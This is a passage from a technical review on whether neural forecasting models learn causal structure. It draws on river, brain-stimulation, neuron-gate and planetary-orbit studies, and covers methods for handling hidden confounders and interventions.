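The paper reports removing two of six arrows but lists only three that remain, so another change may have contributed. With three true arrows, each determines a third of the AUROC. Lade and colleagues sensibly decline to treat even the corrected ranking as evidence about causal discovery.

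The fourth test concerned an apparent benefit of adding simulated interventions to the training data. Doing so had improved Mamba's graphs more than lasso's in all 12 configurations (p < 0.00001), and running more random seeds had made the result look more certain. But the extra seeds had not revealed that the combined dataset was also larger. Compared with an equally large dataset without interventions, Mamba's gain in AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.05. Lade and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of the original advantage to sample size.

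The original interventions also replaced a series with a new random number at every step. When Lade and colleagues instead held the series constant, Mamba's advantage over lasso was significant in only three of 12 configurations and averaged 0.002.

Finally, they tested other methods with the same interventions. The simple Granger test gained 0.040 with 20 series and 0.095 with 30, while Mamba's gains ranged from 0.026 to 0.054, so the remaining benefit was not specific to neural forecasters. Lasso did worse because the random numbers overwrote the values it was trying to predict.

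One of the few positive results that held up came from a configuration with mildly nonlinear effects, where the neural model beat the best tuned regression in 87% of comparisons, by an average of 0.121. Lade and colleagues did not vary the number of series or time steps around this configuration, so it is unclear how general the result is.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Lade and colleagues are more compatible than their claims suggest. Wang and colleagues call transformers inherent causal learners, while Lade and colleagues say that prediction does not discover causal structure.

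| | Wang and colleagues | Lade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Transformer | Mainly Mamba |
| Extraction | Relevance traced through the whole network | Product of first and last weight matrices |
| Time steps | 50,000 to 1,000,000 in simulations | 150 to 1,893 in the main comparisons |
| Baselines | Mostly default settings | Tuned regressions and classical causal methods |
| Score | F1, with a suitable number of arrows supplied | AUROC |

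Both papers find that linear methods are hard to beat on linear systems and that the architecture is not essential. Wang and colleagues got comparable results from a convolutional network in many settings. They say transformers need a lot of data, which fits the poor results of a neural model on short series.

Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that a flexible forecaster can reveal much of a simulated system's graph if it has enough data and the important variables are recorded. Its advantage over classical methods is less certain, because the rule for choosing arrows favored it. Lade and colleagues show that their weight product is a poor way to extract dependencies from Mamba and that a simple regression is often better on short series. Their results don't show that forecasters fail to learn causal dependencies, and their own linear forecaster recovered several graphs almost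 perfectly. Applying both extraction methods to the same trained models would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

### Better forecasts with worse graphs

A more accurate forecaster does not necessarily have a more accurate graph. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) reports that MTGNN, a general forecasting network, had the lowest error on one simulated system despite recovering its connections poorly. On a system of 100 nodes linked by springs, the paper's own model had an error of 0.0056 with a learned graph and 0.0073 with the true one.

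One reason is that the best structure for prediction from limited data can differ from the causal graph, as *Causal Local States* (2026) points out. Suppose a cause has variance 1 and coefficient b. Leaving it out adds b² to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating b from n time steps, which adds about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 1 and 100 time steps, a linear forecaster does better on average without any cause whose coefficient is below 0.1. With 10,000 steps, the threshold falls to 0.01.

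### Rivers

Real measurements bring problems that most simulations leave out, but researchers have to establish the true graph from other information. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that water flows downhill. It contains five years of river-flow measurements from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, and its graph has an arrow from each station to the next one downstream. The team worked out the connections from agency records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked every arrow by hand.

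Stein and colleagues then split the map into small groups of stations and tested several methods. One method, CDMI, trains a deep forecaster and replaces its inputs with artificial series with similar statistical properties. The table shows average AUROC for groups of five stations. In the hidden-cause groups, they had removed a station just above a point where a river splits.

| Method | All connected groups | Single chains | Hidden common cause |
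|---|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| CDMI (deep forecaster) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Arrow from smaller to larger flow | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Arrow to the next larger flow only | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The deep forecaster did no better than a linear VAR and only slightly better overall than a rule that compares average flows and ignores time. Stein and colleagues used the true graph to choose each method's best settings, so all the trained methods would probably do worse in practice.

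Scores were lower with a hidden common cause, but false predictive dependencies cannot explain the whole drop. The rule based on average flow does not use such dependencies, and its score also fell, from 0.75 to 0.66. River splits are rare, and the stations around them may be harder to connect correctly. Rain is a hidden common cause in every group, because it can raise several rivers at once.

*AutoCause* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) points out that the river map leaves out rainfall, snowmelt and reservoir operations. If a method reports a link created by these processes, the link is scored as false. This is correct for shared rain, since the flow at one station does not affect the flow at the other. But if an operator releases water from a reservoir because a gauge on another river is low, the link is causal and the map omits it. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) therefore uses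 the map as geographic context and not to validate its graphs.

Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether agreement between methods identifies true arrows. On simulated data, arrows that most of their four methods supported were true more often than arrows that only one supported. This did not hold for 30 groups of Bavarian stations, probably because shared weather causes the same errors in all the methods.

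Later papers also report modest results on these rivers. In *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025), the best F1 on a group of ten stations was 0.463, with 20% of the data removed. *SC3D* (2026) reports that Neural-GC and TCDF, two methods based on neural forecasters, were much less accurate with 20 stations than with 10.

### Graphs based on distance or expert judgement

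Other benchmarks have weaker evidence for their graphs. CausalTime produces new series with generators trained on real air-quality, traffic and medical data. According to *Robust Causal Discovery in Real-World Time Series with Power-Laws* (2025), CausalTime's reference graph for air quality comes from the distances between sensors. A method can therefore score well by linking nearby sensors, even if their readings are related only because the sensors share the same weather.

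Wang and colleagues used CausalTime to test a one-layer transformer and a simple two-layer network. On the air quality data, the transformer had an AUROC of 0.87 and the simple network 0.91. On the medical data, the scores were 0.72 and 0.87, respectively.

Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, used expert judgement to decide whether each of 71 types of corporate action directly affects each of 11 items in a company's accounts. Their data covered 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Three annotators judged the pairs from their knowledge of accounting, without seeing the data. They classified 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct, and left out 130 uncertain ones. All three agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.

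Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested how well each method ranked the items that an action directly affects above all other items. Causal discovery methods, including a linear Granger test and a neural one, had AUROCs between 0.528 and 0.700. Correlation between each action and later changes in the accounts scored 0.824. But ranking each item by how often annotators had linked it to other actions, without using the company data, scored 0.860.

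A fairer comparison ranks the actions that affect a given item, because a method then can't raise its score by favoring items that are often affected. Correlation scored 0.643 on this test, and no discovery method exceeded 0.579. Many of the actions were too rare for any method to do well. In 132 of the 222 direct pairs, the action occurred too few times for a method to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

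## Tests against real interventions and known mechanisms

A benchmark graph shows which arrows an extracted graph should contain. A more direct test is to intervene on the real system and check whether the matching intervention on the model correctly predicts the result. Neuroscience has useful evidence of this kind because doctors and researchers already stimulate brains electrically and record what happens. Where intervening is impractical, researchers can check whether a trained model has recovered a mechanism already established by other means, such as Newton's law of gravity.

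### Electrical stimulation of the human brain

In *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, Luo, Peng and colleagues trained a separate neural network on resting functional MRI scans from each of 800 people. Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and the scans gave one time series for each of 360 regions of the cortex. Each network predicted the next value of every region from the last three time steps. The researchers then raised the input for only one region and recorded how the forecasts for all the others changed. They repeated this for every region and averaged the results over the 800 people to map the sign and strength of each region's predicted influence on every other region.

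Doctors stimulated the brains of 613 epilepsy patients through implanted electrodes and recorded the electrical responses elsewhere in the brain. The map correlated with these responses, which are in a public dataset, at r = 0.33 across the whole brain. Plain correlations between the regions' resting signals matched the responses less closely, at r = 0.20.

The passive recordings therefore contained some information about the effects of an intervention, and the forecasters' map captured more of it than plain correlation did. But the agreement is modest. The map accounts for about 11% of the variation in the responses (the squared correlation), compared with 4% for plain correlation.

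Some of the shortfall may come from the data rather than from a failure to capture causation. The scans and the stimulation data came from different people, and blood oxygen changes much more slowly than the electrical responses. Noise in the stimulation data also limits the score of any map. If two repeats of the whole stimulation study correlated at 0.5, for example, even a perfect map would be expected to reach only about 0.71. Without an estimate of that limit, it is hard to say how good 0.33 is.

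Hidden common causes are another likely reason. All 360 regions are in the cortex, so the forecasting models had no data from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. *Toward Optimizing Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Cortical Modulation* (2026) describes the thalamus as a hub connected to much of the cortex, so it could drive both regions in many of the recorded pairs. *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this kind of model and treats the recorded signal as the brain's complete state to simplify the problem. This assumption excludes any influence from the thalamus or other unrecorded parts of the brain.

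Of the map's strongest connections, 86% ran in both directions. Luo and colleagues point out that anatomical connections between brain regions also tend to run both ways, but a persistent hidden cause can produce the same pattern.

When the networks ran on their own forecasts, their signals reproduced the real pattern of correlations between regions almost perfectly (r = 0.97). Maps from two separate collections of scans also agreed well (r = 0.86). But a false influence caused by the thalamus would pass both checks, because the thalamus affects the cortex in every brain. The same procedure also agreed with the true responses of a simulated network (r = 0.95), but every unit in that network was recorded, so this shows only that the method can work well when nothing is missing.

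It is also unclear why the map did better than plain correlation. The reason could be that it distinguishes the two directions between regions, or that each forecast takes all the other regions into account, which removes many indirect relationships. Averaging the two directions for each pair and repeating the comparison would help separate these explanations. If the score stayed near 0.33, direction would have contributed little.

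### Stimulation in macaques

Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, recorded and stimulated the same two monkeys, each with 96 electrodes in a 4 by 4 millimetre patch of prefrontal cortex. They first recorded activity while the monkeys sat awake in the dark. They then sent weak pulses through one electrode for 120 milliseconds at a time and measured how much the distribution of activity changed at each of the other electrodes.

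To predict these changes from the resting activity, they used convergent cross-mapping, which does not train a neural network. If X drives Y, then Y's recent history contains traces of X, so an analyst can reconstruct X from that history. The more accurate the reconstruction, the stronger the inferred influence of X on Y.

In both monkeys, pairs of electrodes with a significant stimulation effect had clearly stronger inferred influences at rest than other pairs. Stimulation effects and inferred influences were both larger for electrodes close together, but the relationship between them remained after Nejatbakhsh and colleagues removed the effect of distance.

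Granger causality and four related measures failed to distinguish the two groups of pairs consistently in both monkeys. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues attribute this to strong feedback, nonlinear dynamics, unrecorded inputs and the small share of neurons recorded. Some of the measures may also have failed because they leave out indirect effects. The activity after a pulse includes effects that pass through other electrodes' sites, but a Granger test that conditions on all the other electrodes is designed to exclude them. The group's simulations fit this explanation. A pairwise Granger measure correlated with the effects of stimulation at 0.32, compared with 0.50 for cross-mapping, but the version that conditioned on other units did not correlate significantly.

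Cross-mapping can still go wrong when there is a hidden common cause. In simulations, it tolerated an unrecorded input shared by many units until that input fluctuated about as much as the signal did. But consider the weather station with no pressure log. Each storm value and the barometer reading one hour earlier reflect the same pressure, so an analyst could reconstruct the storm series from the barometer's history with a correlation of 0.8. Cross-mapping would take this as evidence that storms drive the barometer. (The example is unkind to the method, which comes from the theory of deterministic systems, because its pressure varies at random from hour to hour.)

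The experiment measured how much activity changed, but not whether it rose or fell, so it shows that resting activity can help predict which sites will respond to stimulation. This is useful for choosing where to stimulate. Predicting the direction and size of each response would be a harder test.

### Models of partly recorded circuits

Neuroscientists often train recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one time step to the next, to reproduce recordings of neurons. They then study the trained network as a stand-in for the real circuit. In 2024, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues warned in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that such a network can have a different mechanism from the circuit if the recordings cover only part of the circuit. Recordings are nearly always partial. Even recordings of tens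 of thousands of neurons cover a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits, according to the workshop version, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*.

Such a model can put a mechanism in the wrong place, because a persistent hidden cause can make a series appear to affect itself. Suppose an unrecorded group of neurons holds a signal that fades by 10% per step and passes it to a recorded neuron with no memory of its own. The best forecaster predicts that the recorded neuron's activity at the next step will be 90% of its current activity. Raising that activity by one unit and running the forecaster would raise the forecast for ten steps later by 0.35. In the real circuit, the extra activity would have no effect on any later step.

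*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar error in a simulated zebrafish, whose true circuit the researchers know. One group of neurons in that circuit depends on input from another, but a model without structural constraints largely missed this input and relied on spurious feedback within the receiving group. After a strong artificial perturbation, the model's activity wrongly oscillated and returned to normal at the wrong rate.

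Another model in the same work received a list of the connections that could exist between the two groups, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of the connections' signs and strengths, and its response to the push closely matched the true circuit's. Anatomical knowledge of this kind can rule out some of the wrong mechanisms that fit the recordings. Another approach is to train on recordings that include stimulation, as *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) does with electrodes in human brains.

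### The hidden gates of a neuron

Hidden variables matter within a single neuron too. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulses in a squid's giant nerve fibre. Three hidden variables called gates, n, m and h, determine how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the cell membrane. Each gate moves towards a target that depends on the voltage. For m:

rate of change of m = (target − m) / τ

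Here τ is a time constant, and a smaller τ means a faster gate. Hodgkin and Huxley could not observe the gates directly, so they inferred them from the currents they measured.

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested whether trained models could do the same. They used the equations to simulate 2,600 recordings from two types of experiment, and trained models on the current and voltage without any information about the gates. In a current clamp, the experimenter imposes a current and records the voltage. In a voltage clamp, the experimenter imposes a voltage and records the current. Both are system interventions, unlike clamping a forecaster's input. The models therefore learned from controlled experiments, which are usually more informative than passive recordings.

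The main model summarised the last 15 milliseconds in a few internal numbers and used them to predict the next 20. After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a simple decoder to estimate the gates from these numbers and the voltage. They scored it by R², the share of the variation that the estimates explain. With three internal numbers, the average R² for the gates was 0.995 on new recordings from familiar types of experiment. It fell to 0.38 on unfamiliar types, although a model with six internal numbers reached 0.84 on these.

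Zang and colleagues then checked whether the decoded gates followed the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The table gives results for m, the fastest gate, in voltage-clamp experiments.

| Model | R² for the value of m | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, 3 internal numbers | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| Main model, 5 internal numbers | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| Main model, 6 internal numbers | 0.994 | 0.11 |
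| S4D, a general sequence model | 0.993 | 0.41 |
| Latent ODE, a continuous-time model | 0.983 | 0.07 |

Zang and colleagues could decode m almost perfectly from every model, but none of the models had the right dynamics. A system with the right dynamics can pass their test. When they applied it to the true equations rewritten in other coordinates, the R² for the rate of change was 0.995 in one version and 0.970 in another.

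The imposed voltage alone predicted the value of m with an R² of 0.976, so the high scores for m are less impressive than they look. If a voltage step moves the target of m from 0.1 to 0.9 and τ is 0.2 milliseconds, m is within 0.006 of its new target after one millisecond. A decoder that always reported the target for the voltage at each moment would therefore be accurate for nearly all of a 20-millisecond recording. But it would miss the gate's entire response to the step, because its estimate of m would not change while the voltage stayed constant.

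Small errors in the value of a fast gate also become large errors in its rate of change, because the equation divides by τ. With τ at 0.2 milliseconds, an error of 0.02 in m changes the calculated rate by 0.1 per millisecond. Zang and colleagues show that a further error, from the model's own dynamics, can cancel this one or add to it. Two models with equally good estimates of the gates can therefore have very different dynamics.

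Another comparison in the same paper shows why a model needs to represent interventions. Zang and colleagues trained two versions of a method that searches for equations, and gave only one the experimenter's command as an input. Both versions decoded the gates equally well on unfamiliar experiments, with an R² of 0.74. But for rates of change under voltage clamp, the version with the command scored 0.63 and the one without it −0.12, which is worse than always guessing the average.

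### Orbits and the law of gravity

Planetary orbits lack many of the difficulties of brain data, because a simulation can record the position of every body and the motion follows a known law without random noise. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999 and could also generate long orbits accurately.

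Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned the mechanics that Isaac Newton used to explain orbits, or only how to describe them, as Johannes Kepler did. According to Newton, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the transformer further on examples of the correct force and applied it to new solar systems. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions.

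The predictions led to a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and three did not include distance. But a comparison model given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

This comparison favours the model that received the masses. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same orbit even though the forces on them are very different. The transformer had to infer the masses from positions that may reveal little about them. That could explain mistakes about the role of mass, but it does not easily explain formulas that omit distance. The test also measures how the transformer adapts to a new task, not which inputs its original forecasts depend on.

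Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models to predict the next move and then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A model can therefore predict legal moves without telling apart boards that allow the same moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure on orbits came from the transformer's design. The transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together. They found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions to make the models more robust to their own errors. They also varied how many past positions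 each model received.

The table shows how well a linear decoder could recover two kinds of quantity from the new models' internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

When the transformer received two positions of an orbiting body, it represented the force given by Newton's law of gravitation, but when it received 100, it represented the body's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's laws. The model that received 100 positions forecast better because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise.

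Newton's mechanics needs only two positions because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends on the current position. A system graph would therefore have arrows from the last two positions only. But on an undisturbed orbit, two exact positions also determine all the others, so a forecaster can use the older ones without making any mistakes. The levels in the draining tank were redundant in the same way.

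An intervention would distinguish the two models. If a collision changed a planet's velocity, a Newtonian forecaster would recover after two positions from the new orbit. A forecaster that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would then still be using 98 from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a mechanistic model would cope better with situations outside its training data, but their experiments used undisturbed orbits.

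Their result also doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The sun had the same mass in all their simulations, so two positions were enough to determine the acceleration. In the original task the masses varied, and a forecaster would need more history to infer the strength of the sun's pull. The two groups also used different tests. Vafa and colleagues examined how a model generalises after further training, which can't be determined by decoding the force from its internal activity.

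Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the binned coordinates but trained a transformer to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. This improved the forecasts even though the model did not use the angular momentum outputs when forecasting. But Christou and colleagues warn that better estimates of a physical quantity do not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

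In the same paper, models that forecast a simulated pendulum from images became more accurate when they used learned equations of motion to generate each step. The typical error in the angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. Here the equations were part of the forecast calculation, so a better physical model could directly improve the forecast.

Building more mechanics into a model can lead to the correct law. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks that learn a single function, the Lagrangian, which determines every acceleration through the rules of mechanics. After the networks were trained on simulated trajectories, symbolic regression found the correct form of a three-body interaction, apart from small extra terms. A coefficient that should be 3 came out as 3.02 in one run and 3.01 in another.

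### What separates the successes from the failures

How much of the system is recorded matters, but does not explain all these results. The macaque study had some success despite recording only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the cortex, while Vafa and colleagues' transformer received the position of every body and still did not lead to the law of gravity.

The standard of success also differed. In the brain studies, predicted effects only had to be related to real ones, and a map that explained 11% of the variation counted as a success. In the studies of neurons and orbits, success required the correct equations. Liu and colleagues' model with 100 past positions counted as non-Newtonian even though a decoder could recover about 90% of the variation in the force from the model. The brain models would probably have failed an equally strict test.

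Even complete records can leave the mechanism undetermined if the system does not vary enough. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that this is normal when researchers apply machine learning to large sets of indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms then produce essentially the same relationships over the range the data cover, so accurate prediction is weak evidence for any one of them. The successful models of orbits and of the zebrafish also relied on constraints that did not come from the data, namely a short memory, a list of possible connections or the rules of mechanics.

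Whether such a model predicts an intervention correctly depends on how closely the intervention resembles natural variation. Suppose two brain regions, A and B, almost always rise and fall together, but only A affects a third region, with a coefficient of 1. A forecaster that gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each will predict passive recordings nearly perfectly.

| Intervention | Predicted change in the third region | Real change |
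|---|---|---|
| Raise A and B by one unit | 1 | 1 |
| Raise A by one unit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Raise B by one unit | 0.5 | 0 |

Raising both regions together resembles what happens naturally, so the forecast is right even though the model's graph contains a false arrow. Stimulating only one region departs from the natural pattern and exposes the false arrow.

A hidden common cause can make a forecaster's predictions fail even when an intervention resembles natural variation. For example, moving a barometer's needle does not affect the weather, even if the new reading is an ordinary one. If a forecaster was accurate beforehand but fails under a mild, natural-looking intervention, this suggests that something relevant was not recorded. If it fails only when the intervention separates variables that normally move together, redundant inputs are a more likely explanation. The brain studies compared their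 predictions with the effects of stimulating one site at a time, and Nejatbakhsh and colleagues leave stimulating several sites together to future work.

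## Data and assumptions that can support a causal claim

A forecasting model trained only on observational data cannot distinguish system A, in which a hidden variable Z drives both X and Y, from system B, in which X raises Y by 0.8. Distinguishing them requires an assumption about the noise, another recorded variable, or data from interventions.

### Noise that is not normally distributed

In system A, three independent sources act on the pair X(t−1) and Y(t). Z raises both equally, the noise in X raises only X, and the noise in Y raises only Y. System B has two sources, one that raises X by 1 and Y by 0.8, and another that raises only Y. According to a 1973 theorem by Kagan and colleagues, if none of the sources is normally distributed, the records determine these patterns of effects up to scale, so the two systems would be distinguishable.

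If the noise sources are normally distributed, the records cannot identify them, because many different sets of sources fit the same records. For example, the sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are also normal and independent.

Even with non-normal noise, the patterns fit two causal explanations of system A. The noise in X can reach Y only through X, so its pattern shows the effect of X on Y. The effect is 0 if that noise is the source that raises X alone, and 1 if it is the source that raises both X and Y. In either case, the other source is the hidden cause. With normal noise, the records alone would be compatible with an effect of any size.

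Geiger and colleagues showed how timing can remove the remaining ambiguity. They assume that the recorded series X and the hidden series Z together form a VAR with one lag and that there are no more hidden series than recorded ones, which they admit may be a strong assumption. A matrix B contains the direct effects among the recorded series, and C contains the effects of the hidden series on them. They subtract multiples of the last two recorded values from the current one, choosing the matrices U₁ and U₂ so that all older influences cancel:

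X(t) − U₁·X(t−1) − U₂·X(t−2) = N_X(t) + C·N_Z(t−1) + (B − U₁)·N_X(t−1)

N_X and N_Z are the noise in the recorded and hidden series. A shock to a recorded series appears in that series immediately and can appear in others one step later. A shock to a hidden series first appears in the records one step later, in all the recorded series it affects at once. If the noise terms are independent and non-normal, this difference determines B uniquely. It also shows which recorded series share a hidden cause.

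Their other result allows normally distributed noise but assumes that the recorded series do not affect the hidden ones. The variances and covariances then narrow B down to a finite list of candidates. The list has at most two entries for one recorded series, six for two, and 184,756 for ten.

Both results also require a rank condition. Almost all systems of this kind meet it, but system A does not, because its Z has no memory and the current value of Z is therefore unrelated to every current and past value of X and Y.

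Geiger and colleagues tested the non-normal method on 340 months of US cheese, butter and milk prices. They hid the milk price and checked whether the method could recover the effects between cheese and butter that an ordinary regression on all three series had found. The method's estimates were close to those effects, but an ordinary regression on cheese and butter alone was closer. The milk price had only small coefficients in the full regression, so hiding it created little confounding for the method to remove. The data also failed the method's check of its assumptions, probably because prices depended on more than one past month.

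### Graphs that allow for hidden causes

Some causal discovery methods make no assumption about the shape of the noise and can indicate that a link may be due to a hidden cause. *Causal Structure Learning and Effect Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Models and Beyond* (Entner, 2013) describes one of them, tsFCI. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables in a time window and removes an edge if the pair is independent given some set of other recorded variables. It then uses the pattern of removals and the time order to determine what each remaining edge means. LPCMCI, introduced in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020), produces the same kind of graph.

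| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X(t−1) → Y(t) | X is a direct or indirect cause of Y |
| X(t−1) ↔ Y(t) | Neither causes the other, so they share a hidden cause |
| X(t−1) ∘→ Y(t) | Y does not cause X, but X may or may not cause Y |

With enough data, both methods would report X(t−1) ∘→ Y(t) for systems A and B. The circle correctly shows that the records fit either explanation.

Recording a third variable can let the method replace the circle with a definite mark. For example, the mercury barometer's reading depends on room temperature as well as pressure. If the reading caused storms, heating the room would change the reading and therefore the storms, so room temperature and storms would be related. If the records show no such relationship, the method replaces the circle with an arrowhead and reports reading ↔ storm. The forecaster in this example depended on room temperature even though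 room temperature does not affect storms, but the same temperature record can show that the barometer does not cause storms.

The reasoning requires faithfulness, since two effects of room temperature could cancel each other out. It also requires that nothing other than the barometer connects room temperature to storms. If both varied with the season, and the season was not recorded, they would be related whether or not the barometer caused storms, and the circle would remain.

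The edge X → Y supports the claim that changing X can change Y. Even with this edge, X and Y may also share a hidden common cause, so the edge does not justify using the forecaster's slope as the size of the effect.

Earlier methods often miss true links when series persist strongly from step to step, and LPCMCI is designed to miss fewer. When it tests for a link, it controls for the causes it has already found, which removes much of the irrelevant variation. In simulations with 30% of the variables hidden, Gerhardus and Runge found that it recovered many more of the correct edge marks within a time step than earlier methods, and somewhat more of the lagged ones. They proved that it gives the right graph if every independence test is correct, the process is stationary and faithful, and there are no causal loops within a time step.

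Real tests make mistakes. Gerhardus and Runge applied LPCMCI to three years of daily flow in the Iller, the Danube and the Isar. It usually found the true arrow from the Iller to a downstream station on the Danube, and it always linked the Iller and the Isar with a double-headed arrow, as expected if shared weather affects both rivers. But with some settings it also drew an arrow from the Isar to the same Danube station, although the Isar joins the Danube further downstream. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, found that LPCMCI did much better than guessing but was far from optimal, and was weakest on lagged links between variables, which are the links a forecaster's graph contains.

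More data would not remove every circle mark from LPCMCI's graph. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) notes that LPCMCI often cannot identify a single graph even with unlimited data.

As Elvira points out, tsFCI and LPCMCI can flag a possible hidden cause but do not recover it. They mark it with a double-headed arrow, which does not show the hidden variable's values, strength or identity. If three series have double-headed arrows between them, one hidden variable might drive all three, or a different one might drive each pair.

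A state-space model can estimate a hidden series, but only with more assumptions. In the five-variable chain with x₃ unrecorded, Elvira's method recovered every link, including those to and from x₃, when the model was set up with five variables and specified which four were recorded. When the model was set up with only four variables, the method could not recover x₃. In general, different hidden series with different links can produce identical records, and a preference for graphs with few arrows does not establish which series and links are real.

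### Setting a variable at random

An experiment distinguishes system A from system B by changing how X gets its value. Normally, Z partly determines X, so a high X is evidence of a high Z. If a random number generator sets X, the value carries no information about Z or any other hidden variable. Any later relationship between X and Y must come from an effect of X.

Suppose an experimenter sets X at random 100 times, keeping its usual variance of 1.25, and regresses the next value of Y on X. The expected slope is 0 in system A (standard error about 0.10) and 0.8 in system B (standard error about 0.06). The experiment would almost certainly distinguish the two systems, which no amount of passive data can do.

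Under Eichler and Didelez's definition, the settings can be random but still depend on the recorded past, as when a doctor is more likely to raise a dose after a bad reading. The analysis then has to adjust for the records that influenced the settings.

Randomising X lets an experimenter measure its total effect on Y. To test for a direct effect in a chain X → M → Y, the experimenter would also have to hold M fixed.

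The intervention must also change only X. A drug that raises the heart rate might separately widen the blood vessels. Randomly assigning the drug would show the drug's effect on blood pressure, but not whether heart rate affects blood pressure.

Adding experimental data to a forecaster's training set only partly removes a false dependence if no input marks which values the experimenter set. If a coin flip decides at each step of system A whether X arises naturally or is set at random, the best forecast of Y is 0.4·X(t−1), which is half the slope for natural values alone. With an extra input marking the steps on which X was set, the forecaster could learn a slope of 0.8 for natural values and 0 for set ones. To predict the result of an intervention, an analyst would then have to switch the marker to "set" as well as fix the value of X.

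### Interventions without labels

Records from several sites often include unlabelled interventions, such as a promotion in some shops. GRACE, a method by Zhang, Ren and colleagues, uses these interventions. It models each site's coefficients as a set shared by all sites plus a few deviations, and adds a hidden component for common causes.

Suppose that sales of product S affect sales of product B with a coefficient of 0.5 in five regions, and that a promotion raises the coefficient to 0.9 in one of them. An unrecorded factor, such as consumer confidence, also creates a false coefficient of 0.3 from product F to B in all five regions, including the one with the promotion. GRACE uses the change in the coefficient for S as evidence that sales of S affect sales of B.

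Zhang, Ren and colleagues proved that, for linear systems, GRACE can identify the regions where an intervention changed the arrow if the change was large enough and occurred in at least one region but fewer than half. The method penalises deviations, so it takes the value that most regions share as the baseline. If the promotion ran in three of the five regions, the baseline would be 0.9, and GRACE would wrongly mark the other two as having the intervention.

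The proof also assumes that hidden causes distort the coefficients equally everywhere. Zhang, Ren and colleagues warn that this can fail even when the hidden causes work the same way everywhere, because an intervention can change how the recorded variables vary together. In System A, if one site replaced its barometer with a worse one, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 1, the best forecaster's slope there would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The false arrow would then change only at that site, as a real arrow does after an intervention, and could be mistaken for one.

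This method cannot support a causal arrow without an intervention, even if the arrow is real. The method is therefore most useful when the analyst has some reason to think the sites differ in the mechanisms of interest and in little else.

### Training on simulated interventions

A model could also learn to predict the effects of interventions by training on simulated systems, where interventions are easy to carry out. In *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, Thumm and Chen (2026) simulated 100,000 systems of three to ten variables, each with and without an intervention. They trained a small neural network to predict the outcome of the intervention from a description of it and the time series without it. The network can then be applied to a new dataset without further training.

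On 1,000 new simulated systems, the ratio of predicted to true values was 0.95 for queries about an intervention and 0.46 for non-causal queries. Thumm and Chen take this difference as a sign that the network distinguishes the two types of query. But the network's errors were comparable to those of a VAR fitted separately to each dataset, so its advantage so far is speed rather than accuracy.

Such a network cannot extract information that the passive series does not contain. Suppose systems A and B were equally common in training. Their records look the same, so the network would give the same answer for both. Setting X to 2 instead of 0 changes Y by 0 in system A and by 1.6 in system B, so the answer with the smallest squared error is 0.8, which is wrong for both. The choice of simulated systems therefore acts as an assumption about which causal structures are common.

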